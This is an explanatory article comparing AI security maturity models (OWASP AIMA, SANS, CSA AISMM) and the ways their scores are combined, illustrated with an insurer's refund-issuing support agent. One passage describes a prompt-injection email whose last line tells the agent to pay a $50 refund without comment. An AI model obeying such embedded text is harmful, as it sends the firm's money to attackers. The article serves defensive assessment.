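# Security-readiness scoring for AI systems, and the role of STRIDE and MITRE ATLAS

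## What does a security-readiness score measure?

A security-readiness score rates how well an organisation, or one of its systems, can resist and handle attacks on its AI. The score usually comes from a maturity model, which describes a series of levels that an assessor uses to rate the organisation or system. The assessor may be an outside auditor but is often the firm's own security team. Most maturity models divide security into domains, such as incident response, and the assessor scores each one separately. Within each domain, the assessor looks for controls, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit an attack, such as a filter on incoming text, a log of everything a system did, or a rule that a person approves large payments. The domain's level depends on which controls exist and how good the evidence for them is.

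A threshold is the score or requirement that a firm must meet before it can claim a level or put a system into use. For example, *SANS AI Security Maturity Model™ eBook* (Cochran, 2026), written for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, requires every AI agent to have a documented human owner from the third of five stages. An AI agent is a language model that plans steps and acts through tools such as email, databases or payment systems. A firm that cannot say who owns its agents stays below the third stage, however good its filters are.

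Firms want a security-readiness score largely because AI reached their businesses before their security departments had adapted to it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) describes the usual position. By the time the board asks what the security programme is doing about AI, the company has given every employee an AI assistant and approved several agent pilots, sometimes before security staff saw the purchase request. SANS Institute (2026) quotes Cochran on security leaders who had read the published standards, understood the risks and "still did not know what to do on Monday morning". A level in each domain gives the security chief something to report and a next step. In a survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier,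 but 24% checked a tool only once.

Cyber insurers also ask about security. They send applicants a long questionnaire about their safeguards and charge less where security is mature, according to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. The law firm Bowmans reports that insurers increasingly want evidence of AI governance, monitoring and human oversight as well. US state insurance regulators have drawn up a common set of questions about how insurers use AI, which gathers evidence but gives no rating, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. The regulators changed its name from "AI Systems Evaluation Tool" to "AI Risk Evaluation Supplement" to reduce confusion about its purpose. A firm that has scored itself honestly would already have much of the evidence they request.

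The idea of levels is older than software security. Philip Crosby's book *Quality is Free* (1979) contained a grid of five stages through which a company adopts quality practices. Ron Radice and colleagues at IBM, working under Watts Humphrey, adapted the grid to software. Humphrey then took it to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which had been asked for a way to assess the US government's software contractors. The resulting model, set out in full in Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, has five levels. They run from "initial", where success depends on individual effort, to "optimizing", where the whole organisation uses measurements to keep improving its process. Similar models for software security appeared in 2009. Pravir Chandra released OpenSAMM that year, which is now the Software Assurance Maturity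 Model (SAMM) of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer community. McGraw, in *BSIMM*, dates to the same year the first study for the Building Security In Maturity Model, which he wrote with Sammy Migues and Brian Chess. OWASP traces both models to Chandra's work, but they have since diverged. SAMM prescribes activities at three levels for each of 15 practices, and OWASP leaves each organisation to pick its own target. BSIMM is descriptive, and its assessors interview firms and record what they do. Black Duck (2026), the company that now runs BSIMM, built the latest edition on 111 organisations. OWASP has also adapted SAMM to make its AI Maturity Assessment, as Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment* notes.

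Paulk and colleagues distinguished the capability of a process, the range of results one can expect from it, from its performance, the results it actually achieved. A security-readiness score measures capability. It reflects how well a firm is expected to cope with attacks, so a firm can score high without ever having faced a serious one. For the same reason, the score differs from a benchmark. In *AgentStripes*, a maturity model for AI agents, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) point out that attack benchmarks record how an attack turned out, whereas their model is meant to check whether the controls that would contain an attack are present.

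The expectation also rests on a sample of indicators, from which an assessor infers the rest of an organisation's practices. The Cloud Security Alliance chose one to three indicators for each area and level, and says that an organisation that meets one is likely, but not definitely, at or near that level. Some indicators describe practices that nobody would recommend as a final goal. For example, a firm that reconciles three sources of records by hand shows that it can repeat a procedure, which is enough to distinguish the second level from the first.

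The steps between levels are also not equal in size. Paulk and colleagues called their five levels an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances. A firm at level 4 is ahead of a firm at level 2, but it makes no sense to call it twice as secure. Averaging levels is a problem for the same reason, because an average treats the steps as equal.

The Cloud Security Alliance thinks very few organisations should aim for its highest level in every area, because the last step is costly and often adds little safety. Cochran sets a target of Stage 2 for firms that use only a few AI features in bought-in software, and Stage 3 or above for most firms that process regulated data or put AI in front of customers. The SANS Institute adds that a 30-person company with real evidence for Stage 2 is in a stronger position than a large enterprise that claims Stage 3 but cannot document it.

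### Three units of assessment

Scores with nearly the same name can measure quite different things. The broadest scores cover a firm's whole security programme: its policies, staff, registers, monitoring and plans for every AI system it runs. The Cloud Security Alliance's model rates only the whole programme, and the Alliance warns that the result does not show whether a particular AI project is secure. SAMM, BSIMM and the SANS model also rate organisations.

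An assessor can instead rate a single AI system, which is the purpose of OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS). It contains 191 testable requirements, such as "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule," divided into three levels. OWASP advises owners to choose a target level based on the system's risk. The first level is a baseline for all systems, and the second is for systems that face customers, process personal data or make consequential decisions. A firm could therefore set different targets for an internal tool that summarises meeting notes and a chatbot that handles medical claims, and both could meet them.

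Some scores have a still narrower scope and cover only one released version of an agent. Naik and colleagues tie each rating to a single snapshot of the code, and the rating lapses when the developer publishes a new release. This is reasonable, because a new release may drop the step that made a person approve payments, and the old rating would not show the change. Ratings based on watching the agent run can lapse sooner, because an agent often depends on a model that another company hosts, and its behaviour may change when that company changes the model.

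Organisations also change more slowly than agents. Paulk and colleagues estimated that an organisation might need several years to climb from the first level to the second and about two years for most later steps. A developer can alter an agent's instructions in an afternoon. The Cloud Security Alliance considers it reasonable to reassess a programme yearly, but that would be far too infrequent as the only check on an agent that changes every week.

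Readers can draw the wrong conclusion if they treat a score for a firm as a score for one of its AI systems, or the reverse. A firm with an excellent security programme may still have one careless team whose agent can read everything, and a carefully built agent may run in a firm where nobody checks its logs. A customer who hears that a supplier is "at level 4" learns little unless the supplier also says what was assessed, who assessed it and when.

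### Readiness to adopt AI is something else

Many assessments of "AI readiness" measure whether an organisation is ready to use AI productively, not whether its AI systems are secure. A well-known early example comes from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation that also publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *The MITRE AI Maturity Model and Organizational Assessment Tool Guide* (Bloedorn, Kotras and colleagues, 2023) defines six "pillars" and 20 "dimensions", and assesses each dimension with one multiple-choice question that has five levels. The dimensions include culture, partnerships, workforce development and user trust. One is called "Security and Privacy", but it deals mainly with protecting personal data. Security also appears in a few other places, such as among the things to monitor once a system is in use, but it is a small part of the model.

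An organisation could do very well on this model, with a funded strategy, trained staff and enthusiastic managers, yet have no defence against someone who manipulates its chatbot. Bloedorn and colleagues partly recognise this problem, cautioning assessors that a well-defined data security policy may miss the vulnerabilities AI introduces if nobody has revised it for AI. Successful adoption can even widen the gap between an organisation's rating and its security, since each new system in use is another target. Cochran therefore tells organisations with high AI adoption and a workforce that understands AI poorly to bring their governance up to Stage 3 at once, whatever technical threats they face.

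### An insurer and its support agent

Suppose an insurance company runs a typical AI agent for customer support. The agent reads customers' emails, searches a store of documents and issues refunds of up to $50 without human approval.

Naik and colleagues describe an agent as a control loop around a language model, in which the model plans, calls tools, acts on its surroundings and decides when to stop. A tool is a program outside the model that runs when the model calls it. The insurer's agent has a mailbox tool, a document search tool and a refund tool. When a customer writes that the company charged her a $40 fee twice, the agent reads her email, looks up her policy and the refund rules, concludes that she is right, calls the refund tool to return $40, sends a reply and stops.

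Another email looks like a routine question about cover, but its last line says that a manager has approved a $50 refund to a certain account and that the support agent should pay it without comment. The model receives the insurer's instructions and the customer's email together as text, so it may treat the last line as an instruction and follow it. This is prompt injection, in which text in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can do this with only the support address, without a password or a conventional flaw in the insurer's software.

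The email has crossed a trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that the firm trusts differently. Anyone can write to the mailbox, but only the insurer's staff write the agent's instructions. Another boundary lies between the agent and the payment system, which carries out the agent's requests much as it would a clerk's. Identifying these boundaries is a large part of threat modelling, which sets out systematically what an attacker could do to a system, how, and what would stop it.

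The insurer can install controls such as guardrails, which are filters or rules that check what enters or leaves the model. One guardrail might look for sentences in an email that address the agent rather than the company, and another might block a reply that contains a different customer's policy number. To find out whether the guardrails work, the insurer can use red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Staff or hired testers write hostile emails and see what the agent does with them.

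Least privilege is the practice of giving a person or program only the access its task needs, on the assumption that some attack will get through. To refund one customer, the agent needs that customer's file and the power to repay that customer. The insurer's agent has far more access because its single account can open every file in the store and send a refund to anyone. The $50 limit restricts the size of each refund but not who receives it. The World Economic Forum warns of agents that accumulate excessive privileges and that attackers can manipulate through prompt injection. A firm in this position can build better controls or reduce what the agent may do. OWASP's framework for agents, published in June 2026, presents a similar choice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).

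An assessor rates the support agent, together with the people and procedures around it, in five domains. Each score runs from 0 (the assessor finds nothing in place) to 5 (the insurer does the work routinely and can prove it). The scores are illustrative.

| Domain | What the assessor examines | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | The insurer's account of how someone could attack the agent and what would stop them | 4 |
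| Input and output controls | The guardrails on incoming emails and outgoing replies | 4 |
| Red-teaming | The attacks the insurer stages on its own agent, and what it does about the results | 3 |
| Agent permissions | What the agent can read and do, compared with what its task needs | 1 |
| Incident response | How well staff can notice, stop and repair an attack on the agent | 3 |

The insurer can score 4 for threat modelling and 1 for agent permissions because its security team wrote down months ago that a hostile email could reach the refund tool, but the agent still works through the same account.

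## Which scoring models are in use, and what do they cover?

Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026) lists five models that standards bodies, training organisations and universities released between August 2025 and June 2026. It leaves out the many that security vendors wrote to go with their products. Two of the five deal mainly with how a firm adopts AI. The model from Accenture and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute includes risk and governance as one of eight dimensions of adoption, and OWASP's Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model compares the kinds of AI a firm runs with how well it governs them. The other three rate how a firm protects its AI: OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA), the SANS AI Security Maturity Model, and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM).

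### OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment

OWASP released AIMA in August 2025 in a project led by Matteo Meucci, who founded OWASP's Italian chapter and ran its Testing Guide for 14 years. In his conference talk *AI Inside*, Meucci (2025) places AIMA in the history of software security. In the early 2000s, firms tested software months or years after putting it into use. They gradually tested earlier, and since about 2019 they have tested during development. Meucci argues that AI needs attention for even longer, because an AI system drifts after release and a change that makes it fairer may also make it less robust.

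OWASP therefore built AIMA on SAMM, its model for ordinary software. AIMA has eight domains. Five of them (Governance, Design, Implementation, Verification and Operations) are SAMM's five divisions, which follow a system from the first policies to daily use. OWASP added Responsible AI, Data Management and Privacy. SecurityCareers.help's *Building Trustworthy AI* lists the narrower practices in each domain. For example, Design covers threat assessment, security requirements and security architecture, while Verification covers security testing, tests against the requirements and architecture reviews.

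An assessor rates each practice at Level 1, 2 or 3, or at 0 if the firm does nothing appreciable. Tripwire describes Level 1 as ad hoc awareness and Level 3 as a fully integrated process that the firm keeps improving. The criteria fall into two streams, "Create & Promote" and "Measure & Improve". In threat assessment, the first would cover writing threat models and persuading every team to write them, and the second would cover checking whether the models are complete and up to date. The division is useful because a firm that starts a practice well may still fail to notice when it lapses.

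Meucci intends the questions for technical teams, managers, lawyers and auditors. Tripwire warns that no single team can own the assessment, and that many organisations underestimate the time and expertise it takes. According to Cyber Compliance Watch's *OWASP AIMA*, the worksheets can be used for self-assessment and for external audits. A firm can choose a lightweight or a detailed assessment. In a lightweight assessment, the assessor interviews staff, reads some documents and fills in the worksheets. In a detailed one, the assessor also looks for proof. For example, if staff say that they regularly assess the risks of their AI models, the assessor reads those risk assessments and checks their quality.

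SecurityCareers.help describes yes/no questions, whereas Meucci shows four possible answers, from no maturity to full maturity. A firm that has threat models for half its systems would have to answer "no" on a strict yes/no worksheet but could claim partial credit on a graded one. Meucci's description is the safer guide because he leads the project and presented the graded answers alongside version 1.0.1 of its assessment toolkit.

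Meucci also recommends using AIMA to judge AI suppliers. He ranks a supplier with a certificate from an AIMA assessment above one with only an internal report. A supplier that mentions encrypted web connections and its own guidelines comes last.

AIMA covers the widest range of subjects of the three models, which makes its overall result hard to read as a security score. Fairness, transparency and users' control over their data all count towards it, so a firm that handles ethics well but has weak defences could still get a respectable result. A reader who cares about attacks should look at Design, Implementation, Verification and Operations separately. Even there, no practice specifically covers what an AI agent may read or do, which is a notable gap because firms were already giving agents access to their systems when AIMA was published.

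### The SANS AI Security Maturity Model

Chris Cochran, field security chief and vice-president of AI security at the SANS Institute, wrote the SANS model, which SANS published on 11 May 2026. The full version is an eBook that describes each of five stages, with controls, metrics and steps for moving up. SANS also offers a free online questionnaire, *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), which takes about ten minutes. It has 15 questions in three groups of five, which SANS calls pillars.

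| Pillar | Subjects of the questions |
|---|---|
| Protect: securing the firm's AI | 1 Inventory of AI systems and their owners; 2 Origin and integrity of models and plugins; 3 Agent identity and permissions; 4 Adversarial testing; 5 Secure development |
| Utilize: using AI for defence | 6 Threat detection; 7 Sorting alerts and responding to them; 8 Hunting for threats; 9 The security team's AI skills; 10 Checking vendors' claims about AI |
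| Govern: policy and oversight | 11 Acceptable-use policy; 12 Who decides about AI; 13 Tracking and measuring AI risk; 14 Incident response and audit trails; 15 Staff training |

For each question, SANS describes the scores from 0 to 5, and the respondent picks the closest description. Question 1 is whether the firm can produce a current inventory of every AI system, model and agent, with an owner, an approved use and a classification of the data involved. A firm that has no inventory and discovers its AI by accident scores 0 or 1. A firm that lists only officially approved tools, and knows the list has gaps, scores 2. A complete list with owners and approved uses scores 3. A firm scores 4 if it also measures how complete the list is and reviews it on a schedule, and 5 if it finds and reconciles AI systems automatically and continuously.

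If the insurer has listed its support agent but nobody has checked whether claims handlers paste customers' letters into a public chatbot, it should score 2, however carefully it has documented the agent.

The scores 0 and 1 have the same description in every question, so SANS gives no guidance on choosing between them. The descriptions of higher scores are more specific, and some refer to outside frameworks. For example, to score 3 on question 4, a firm must have mapped its defences to MITRE ATLAS techniques.

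The SANS questionnaire is a self-assessment for security teams and executives. Nobody outside the firm checks the answers, but SANS tells respondents to give themselves no more than 2 for anything they cannot support with a document, policy or metric. At the end, respondents choose an industry profile, which changes how much each pillar counts.

The fifteen questions do not cover everything in the eBook. Cochran sets out a "Principle of Least Agency", under which a firm confirms that an agent needs to act autonomously before deciding what access to give it. The questionnaire covers the agent's credentials and access, but not whether it needs autonomy. It also has no questions on privacy or on bias in a system's output, which AIMA covers in separate domains or practices. Leaving them out keeps the result more focused on security, but a firm that wants to check its handling of personal data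 will need another tool.

SANS has since added the *SANS AI Security Maturity Model (Gulf Region) eBook*, an edition for security leaders in the Gulf. It has the same three pillars and five stages.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's AISMM

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security guidance for cloud computing, released its own model eight days after SANS published one. In *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, Rich Mogull, the Alliance's chief analyst, says the model took more than a year of research and several months of writing with specialists (Mogull, 2026). The Alliance copied the structure of its Cloud Security Maturity Model, which hundreds of organisations have used over several years.

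The names are easy to confuse. Cochran's *AI Security Maturity Model eBook* (2026), a one-page summary of the SANS model, also uses the abbreviation "AISMM" in its download link, and both models have five steps. A supplier that claims "AISMM Level 4" should therefore say which model it used.

The Alliance also uses "domain" differently from OWASP. In AISMM, a domain is a group of four of the twelve categories that an assessor scores.

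| Domain | Categories and their codes |
|---|---|
| Foundational | Governance (GOV), Organization Management (ORG), Identity and Access Management (IAM), Security Monitoring (MON) |
| Structural | Infrastructure Security and Resilience (INF), Model Security (MOD), Application Security (APP), Data Security (DAT) |
| Procedural | Risk & Provider Assessment and Management (RSK), AI-Supported Development and Supply Chain Security (DEV), Privacy, Compliance and Audit (CMP), Incident Response (IR) |

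The Cloud Security Alliance advises most programmes to start with the foundational categories, because a firm that cannot govern its AI or control identities will find the rest of the model "mostly aspirational". It considers data security most organisations' weakest area.

AISMM uses control objectives instead of questions. Each is a statement, one to three sentences long, of what is true once a firm has a certain capability. Each also has a code, such as MOD-03.1 for the first objective at Level 3 in Model Security. Level 1 has no objectives because the Alliance defines it as having no AI-specific capabilities. From Level 2 upwards, an assessor compares the firm with the few objectives listed for each level.

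For each objective, the workbook shows whether software can check it or a person must. It also lists matching entries in the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls for AI systems, and in outside frameworks such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the US government's guide to managing AI risk. A companion document explains the reasoning behind each objective and lists evidence to examine, such as logs, configurations and training records. A firm may replace an objective with one that suits it better, provided the replacement represents the same level. This makes the model easier to fit to a particular firm but makes results harder to compare between firms.

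AISMM also separates firms by how they obtain their AI. Some run a model on their own machines, some use one through a cloud company's managed service, and others call a model provider directly or buy software with AI built in. The Alliance marks each objective with the arrangements it applies to. If the insurer's support agent calls a model provider directly, the insurer can skip objectives that apply only to firms with their own model servers.

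The Alliance intends AISMM for security chiefs, with help from architects, compliance staff, engineers and the people who monitor for attacks. It suggests starting with a 30-minute discussion of where the firm stands in each category and leaving the control objectives for later. It also assumes that the firm already runs an ordinary security programme, based on an established standard such as ISO/IEC 27001, to cover matters such as laptops and staff vetting. A good AISMM score therefore cannot show that a firm is secure in general, since a firm with sound AI practices and neglected laptops could score well.

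### Where the five domains appear

The insurer's assessor rated the support agent in five domains. The table shows where to look for each one in the three models.

| Domain | AIMA | SANS model | AISMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Threat assessment, in Design | No question of its own; one phrase in question 5 | No category of its own; nearest is RSK, which includes risk assessment of AI projects |
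| Input and output controls | No practice of its own; nearest is security architecture, in Design | Question 5, together with secure development | APP; also DAT (cleaning of outputs) and MON (logs of guardrail violations) |
| Red-teaming | Security testing, in Verification | Question 4 | No category of its own |
| Agent permissions | No practice of its own; nearest is security architecture, in Design | Question 3 | IAM; also APP (limits on tools) |
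| Incident response | Incident management, in Operations | Question 14 | IR |

Only incident response has a clear place in all three models. Of the three, the SANS questionnaire covers threat modelling least. Question 5 lists it with secure training pipelines, checks on training data, guardrails and detection of prompt injection. One answer covers all five subjects, and none of the descriptions for scores 0 to 5 mentions threat modelling. A score of 4, for example, requires secure pipelines, records of model versions, real-time detection of prompt injection and guardrails on the calls an agent makes to other software. A firm could have all of these without ever writing down how someone might attack its systems, and an excellent threat model would do little for its score.

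The Alliance does not mention threat modelling or red-teaming in its descriptions of the twelve categories. Individual control objectives may still cover them, but a summary by category would not show whether a firm does either well. The omission is odd because the model covers AI providers, coding assistants and audit evidence separately. One possible reason is that the Alliance organised the categories around the permanent functions of a security department, several of which use both methods.

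The insurer's result would depend on which model it used. Its assessor gave it 4 for threat modelling and 1 for agent permissions. AIMA would credit the good threat model under threat assessment, but it has no separate practice for the over-powerful account, which would come up only if somebody raised it while discussing the architecture. The SANS questionnaire covers threat modelling only as part of question 5, but question 3 would reveal the account. The insurer would score 0 or 1 on question 3 if other programs or people use the same credentials, and perhaps 2 if only the agent uses them, since SANS reserves 3 for firms that limit every agent's access. The Alliance's IAM category would also reveal the account, because it includes the scope of what agents may do. Of the three, AIMA would make the insurer look best, because it has a practice for the insurer's best domain and none for its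 worst.

### Where the models disagree

The models disagree most clearly about a firm's own use of AI for defence. SANS devotes five of its 15 questions to it. For example, question 6 is whether the firm detects threats with AI that it has tuned to its own environment, and question 8 is whether it uses AI to look for intruders before any alarm sounds. Strike Graph's *An AI Security Maturity Model for CISOs, with Chris Cochran (SANS)* (2026) gives Cochran's reason. Half the guests at his dinners for security leaders still call themselves AI sceptics, and he argues that this is too risky because attackers already use AI.

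The Cloud Security Alliance deliberately leaves a security team's own use of AI out of its model, calling it a worthwhile topic for a different one. The model includes AI tools only where they help protect the firm's AI, such as software that discovers which AI systems are running. Mogull adds that the Alliance has separate research on defending against attackers who have AI.

The Alliance's choice is better for judging how well a firm protects its own AI. If the insurer bought an AI product that sorts security alerts, its SANS result might rise, but an attacker could still use an email to get a refund from the support agent. The SANS total can also understate a firm's protection, perhaps by more, because it caps the overall stage at one above the weakest pillar. A firm with excellent protection and governance but no AI in its security team would still end up near the bottom. One argument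 for the SANS approach is that better detection may help a firm notice that someone has hijacked an agent. SANS also reports each pillar separately, so a reader interested only in the firm's own AI can look at Protect and Govern and ignore the total.

The models also differ on whether they cover single AI projects. AISMM rates only the programme, so the Alliance refers firms that want to examine a particular system to the AI Controls Matrix. The matrix has a questionnaire on which a provider or user of AI states which controls it has. The insurer would use AISMM to learn whether it routinely manages agents' permissions, and the matrix to examine the support agent. The Alliance accepts that many of AISMM's control objectives would also work on a single system, although it did not design them for that.

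SANS does not separate the two so strictly. A firm scores 3 on question 3 only if every agent has its own identity, limited access and a human owner. One exception should therefore keep the firm at 2, if the person answering knows about it. In AIMA the firm sets the scope of the assessment, and SecurityCareers.help advises noting when a central department handles an activity instead of marking the activity as missing. Unlike AgentStripes, by Naik and colleagues, none of the three rates a single released version of an agent.

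OWASP starts from the development lifecycle. The Alliance describes OWASP's work on AI maturity as the view of developers and application security engineers, and its own as the view from the security chief's office. That fits AIMA's structure, but Meucci assigns the technical testing of AI systems to another OWASP publication, the AI Testing Guide, and presents AIMA as a governance tool covering awareness, policies, processes and accountability. In practice, AIMA is more useful to a firm that builds AI than to one that buys it. OWASP says that AIMA should also guide decisions about acquiring AI, but practices such as secure build and the handling of training data have little relevance to an insurer that rents its model. SANS covers buyers more directly, with question 2 on checking the origin and integrity of bought-in models before use and question 10 on telling real AI capability in security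 products from marketing.

Cycode objects that nearly all these models concentrate on the AI systems a firm deploys and neglect the AI that writes the firm's software. Coding agents choose software components and write code that becomes part of the product, and a bad choice there can compromise a system that has no chatbot in it. Cycode acknowledges that AISMM covers this in its DEV category, but says that is only one of twelve categories. Cycode sells security tools for this kind of development, so it has a commercial interest in the objection, but the SANS questionnaire supports its point. Question 5 is about building models and agents securely, and no question is devoted to the code that such agents write for the firm.

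### Who reviewed them

OWASP developed AIMA openly, with a draft in a public code repository where anyone could propose changes. OWASP based it on SAMM, whose structure software teams had used for years. That experience lends some support to the five domains AIMA took from SAMM, but less to the three that OWASP added.

SANS used a smaller group. Cochran took suggestions from practitioners in several countries and tried the model in field assessments. The review panel included contributors from Microsoft, the security company Zenity, Aizome, the Cloud Security Alliance and the OWASP AI Exchange, a separate OWASP project that collects guidance on AI security. Shortly after that review, the Alliance released its own model, which excludes a third of the SANS questions by design. The two organisations evidently knew each other's work, so the difference in scope looks like a considered disagreement.

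The Alliance asked the public to comment on AISMM's structure and received more than 600 comments on the categories, domains and level definitions. According to Mogull, these comments led the Alliance to add the marking for how a firm obtains its AI, move the boundaries of several categories, and describe more clearly what each level looks like in practice.

Specialists drafted and revised the control objectives, but the Alliance published them in version 1.0 before the public could comment. Mogull said so when the model came out, explaining that security teams needed something at once and that public review would come next. He expects users to find some objectives ambiguous, too strict or too lax, and others missing. Assessors use the objectives to decide whether a firm is at Level 2 or Level 4, so the 600 comments support the choice of twelve categories far more than they support any particular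 rating.

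## How do answers become a score?

The insurer's assessor gave the support agent 4, 4, 3, 1 and 3 in the five domains, and the 1 was for agent permissions. If the board wants a single number, it could be 3.0, 2.7, 2 or 1, depending on how the assessor combines those levels.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (4 + 4 + 3 + 1 + 3) ÷ 5 | 3.0 |
| Weighted mean, with permissions counted twice | (4 + 4 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 3) ÷ 6 | 2.7 |
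| Cap at one above the lowest domain | The smaller of 3.0 and 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Minimum | The lowest of the five | 1 |
| Gate: no Level 3 without at least 3 for permissions | 1 is less than 3 | Below Level 3 |

### What each rule assumes

With a plain mean, a firm can make up for weakness in one domain with strength in another. If the insurer raised its scores for threat modelling and for input and output controls from 4 to 5, its mean would rise to 3.4, but the agent could still send a refund to anyone.

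The mean also treats the steps between levels as equal, and unequal steps can change which of two firms scores higher. The insurer and a firm with 3 in every domain both have a mean of 3.0. If the step from 3 to 4 is much harder than the earlier ones, Level 4 might be worth 6, which would raise the insurer's mean to 3.8 and put it ahead. If most of the protection instead comes from reaching Level 3, Levels 1, 3 and 4 might be worth 1, 5 and 5.5, which would give the insurer 4.4 and the other firm 5. Both sets of values keep the levels in the right order, so the levels alone are not enough to tell which firm is ahead.

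An assessor can give some domains more weight, but moderate weights change the score little. Counting permissions twice lowers the insurer's result from 3.0 to 2.7, which many readers would round back to 3. To reach 2.0, the assessor would have to count permissions six times as heavily as any other domain. Counting permissions twice also treats one step there as worth two steps in any other domain, and an assessor rarely has evidence for such a ratio. The OpenSSF Scorecard, which runs automated security checks on open-source code, uses a mean weighted by risk, as Naik and colleagues note.

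Using the lowest domain score as the overall score avoids the problem of unequal steps, because the lowest domain stays lowest however the levels are spaced. It assumes that levels are comparable across domains, so that a 1 for permissions is as bad as a 1 for incident response. Naik and colleagues trace the rule to the ML Test Score, a 2017 checklist for machine-learning systems, which takes the lowest of four section scores so that a team cannot neglect any section. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that outside assessors rate each stage of a system's life from 1 to 4 and give the whole system the rating of its worst stage.

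The usual argument for the minimum, that attackers choose where to attack, is convincing when each domain is a separate way in. But the insurer's domains partly back each other up, since a hostile email must get past the guardrails before the agent's excessive access does any harm. A minimum of 1 gives no credit for the guardrails. It also gives the insurer the same score as a firm with 1 in every domain, and it wouldn't change if the insurer raised red-teaming from 3 to 5.

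A cap is a compromise that uses the mean but limits how far the score can rise above the weakest domain. With a cap of one above the lowest domain score, the insurer gets 2 and the firm with 1 everywhere gets 1, so the insurer still gets credit for its work in other domains. The size of the allowance is a matter of judgement, and it strongly affects the score. A cap of two above the lowest would leave the insurer's mean of 3.0 unchanged.

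A gate is a requirement that a firm must meet to reach a level, whatever its other scores. The strictest gates are cumulative. Defra's *Scoring & Implementation*, part of a scheme from the UK's environment department that covers 17 dimensions of AI use in software development, requires an organisation to meet every criterion at a level and at every lower level. A gate works only if whoever wrote it foresaw the right weakness. The illustrative gate on permissions stops the insurer, but a gate requiring a 3 in incident response would let it through. Where a model has both gates and weights, the gates can easily matter more than the weights, and in AgentStripes they decided the levels.

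### The SANS method

The SANS questionnaire combines a weighted mean with caps. Respondents first limit their answers according to the evidence they hold. Each of the three pillars, Protect, Utilize and Govern, gets a score from 0 to 5. The tool multiplies each pillar's score by an industry-specific weight, adds the results to get a raw score, converts that into a raw stage, and then applies two cap rules.

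According to Cochran, Protect and Govern count for 35% each by default, and Utilize for 30%. Govern counts for 40% in the government and defence profile and 45% in the education and research profile. The SANS Institute gives Utilize less weight in most profiles because advanced use of AI for defence cannot offset basic failures in the other two pillars.

A firm that scores 4 for Protect, 4 for Utilize and 1 for Govern has a raw score of 1.6 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.8 under illustrative weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The real profiles give similar results, with 2.95 by default, 2.8 for government and defence, and 2.65 for education and research. In all of them the caps limit the firm to Stage 2, one above its Govern score, so the choice of industry doesn't change the stage of a firm with such uneven scores.

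Whether the cap changes the stage depends on rounding. If the tool rounds to the nearest whole number, 2.8 becomes Stage 3 and the cap lowers it to Stage 2. If the tool rounds down, the firm is already at Stage 2 and the cap has no effect. When the imbalance is larger, the cap lowers the stage under either kind of rounding. A firm with 5 for Protect, 5 for Utilize and 1 for Govern has a raw score of 3.6 by default, which would be Stage 3 or 4, but the cap lowers it to Stage 2.

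SANS caps the overall stage with two rules. The Governance Floor Rule limits it to one above the Govern pillar's stage, and the Minimum Pillar Rule limits it to one above the lowest pillar's score.

As worded, the Governance Floor Rule adds nothing to the Minimum Pillar Rule, with one possible exception. The Minimum Pillar Rule limits the result to one above the lowest pillar, and the Governance Floor Rule limits it to one above Govern. Govern is one of the three pillars, so the lowest pillar can never score higher than Govern, and the Minimum Pillar Rule is at least as strict. The possible exception arises because one rule refers to a stage and the other to a score. The governance rule could lower a result further only if the tool gave Govern a stage below the whole number in its score, such as Stage 2 for a score of 3.1. The rule explains why SANS puts governance first, but to affect results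 it would have to be stricter, for instance by keeping the overall stage no higher than Govern's.

The Minimum Pillar Rule can put very different firms at the same stage. A firm with 4 for Protect, 1 for Utilize and 4 for Govern has a default raw score of 3.1, and the cap puts it at Stage 2. The firm with 1 for Govern is also at Stage 2, although it hardly governs its AI. A customer would need to see the three pillar scores to tell the firms apart.

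The caps also miss weaknesses within a pillar. Suppose a pillar's score is the mean of its five answers, and a firm answers 4 to every Protect question except the one on agent credentials, where it answers 1. Its Protect score is 3.4. With 3 for Utilize and 3 for Govern, its raw score is 3.14, and neither cap applies because no pillar scores below 3. The firm reaches Stage 3 with agents that share credentials with other programs, even though Cochran makes managing agents' identities mandatory from that stage. Users of the questionnaire should check that requirement separately, because a mean of this kind would not enforce it.

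The limit of 2 for undocumented claims applies before these steps. If a firm does Stage 4 work on all five Govern questions but has documents for only two, its answers become 4, 4, 2, 2 and 2, and their mean falls from 4 to 2.8. The rule gives firms a strong reason to document their work, but a firm with no documents can still claim 2 on every question and reach Stage 2. Cochran describes the limit as automatic, but the online questionnaire asks respondents to apply it to themselves, so its strictness depends on the person answering. A document also doesn't prove that a firm does what it describes, since a policy that forbids shared credentials counts as support whether or not anyone has followed it.

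### Partial credit in SAMM and AIMA

AIMA follows SAMM's scoring, according to SecurityCareers.help. OWASP SAMM's *SAMM Scoring* sets out the current arithmetic. For each activity, an assessor records one of four answers, worth 0 if the firm does not do the activity, 0.25 if it does it in some of its applications, 0.5 for half of them and 1 for most. A stream's score is the sum of the scores for its three activities, one for each maturity level. A practice's score is the mean of its two streams' scores, and the scores for domains and for the whole organisation are means of the scores below them.

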